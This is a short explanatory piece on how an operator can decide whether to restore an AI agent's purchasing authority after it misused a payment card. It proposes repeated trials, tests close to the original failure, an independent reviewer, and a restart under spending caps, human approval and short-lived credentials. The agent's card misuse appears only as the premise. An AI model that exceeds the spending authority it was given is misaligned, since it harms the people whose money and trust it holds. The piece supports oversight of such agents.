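A cardholder whose card was withdrawn for misuse can get it back by repaying the money, completing training and persuading a supervisor that they won't misuse it again. A promise from an AI agent provides very little assurance, even if the agent apologizes fluently and describes exactly what it did wrong, because a new session with the same model and instructions will usually start without any memory of that conversation.

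The operator should instead require evidence that something has changed. It can first repeat the failed task many times with the original setup and no real money. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in 20 percent of those attempts. The operator then changes the instructions and repeats the task 20 more times. If the change had made no difference, the chance of avoiding the mistake all 20 times would be only about 1 percent, so 20 attempts without it would be good evidence that the fix works for that task.

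The operator should test the agent in the circumstances that caused the failure and in close variations, such as similar products from other sellers. A general test is much less informative, because 300 ordinary purchases will usually miss a fault that affects only one purchase in a thousand. If the mistake never recurs with the original setup, the operator hasn't found the cause and should restore the agent only with tighter limits.

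Someone outside the team that runs the agent should decide when it may buy again, because the team has deadlines to meet and naturally wants to believe its fix worked. The agent can restart with one approved seller, a daily cap of perhaps $200, and a person who approves its first 50 purchases. Its new credentials should expire soon, so that it loses its authority again unless somebody reviews those purchases and renews it.
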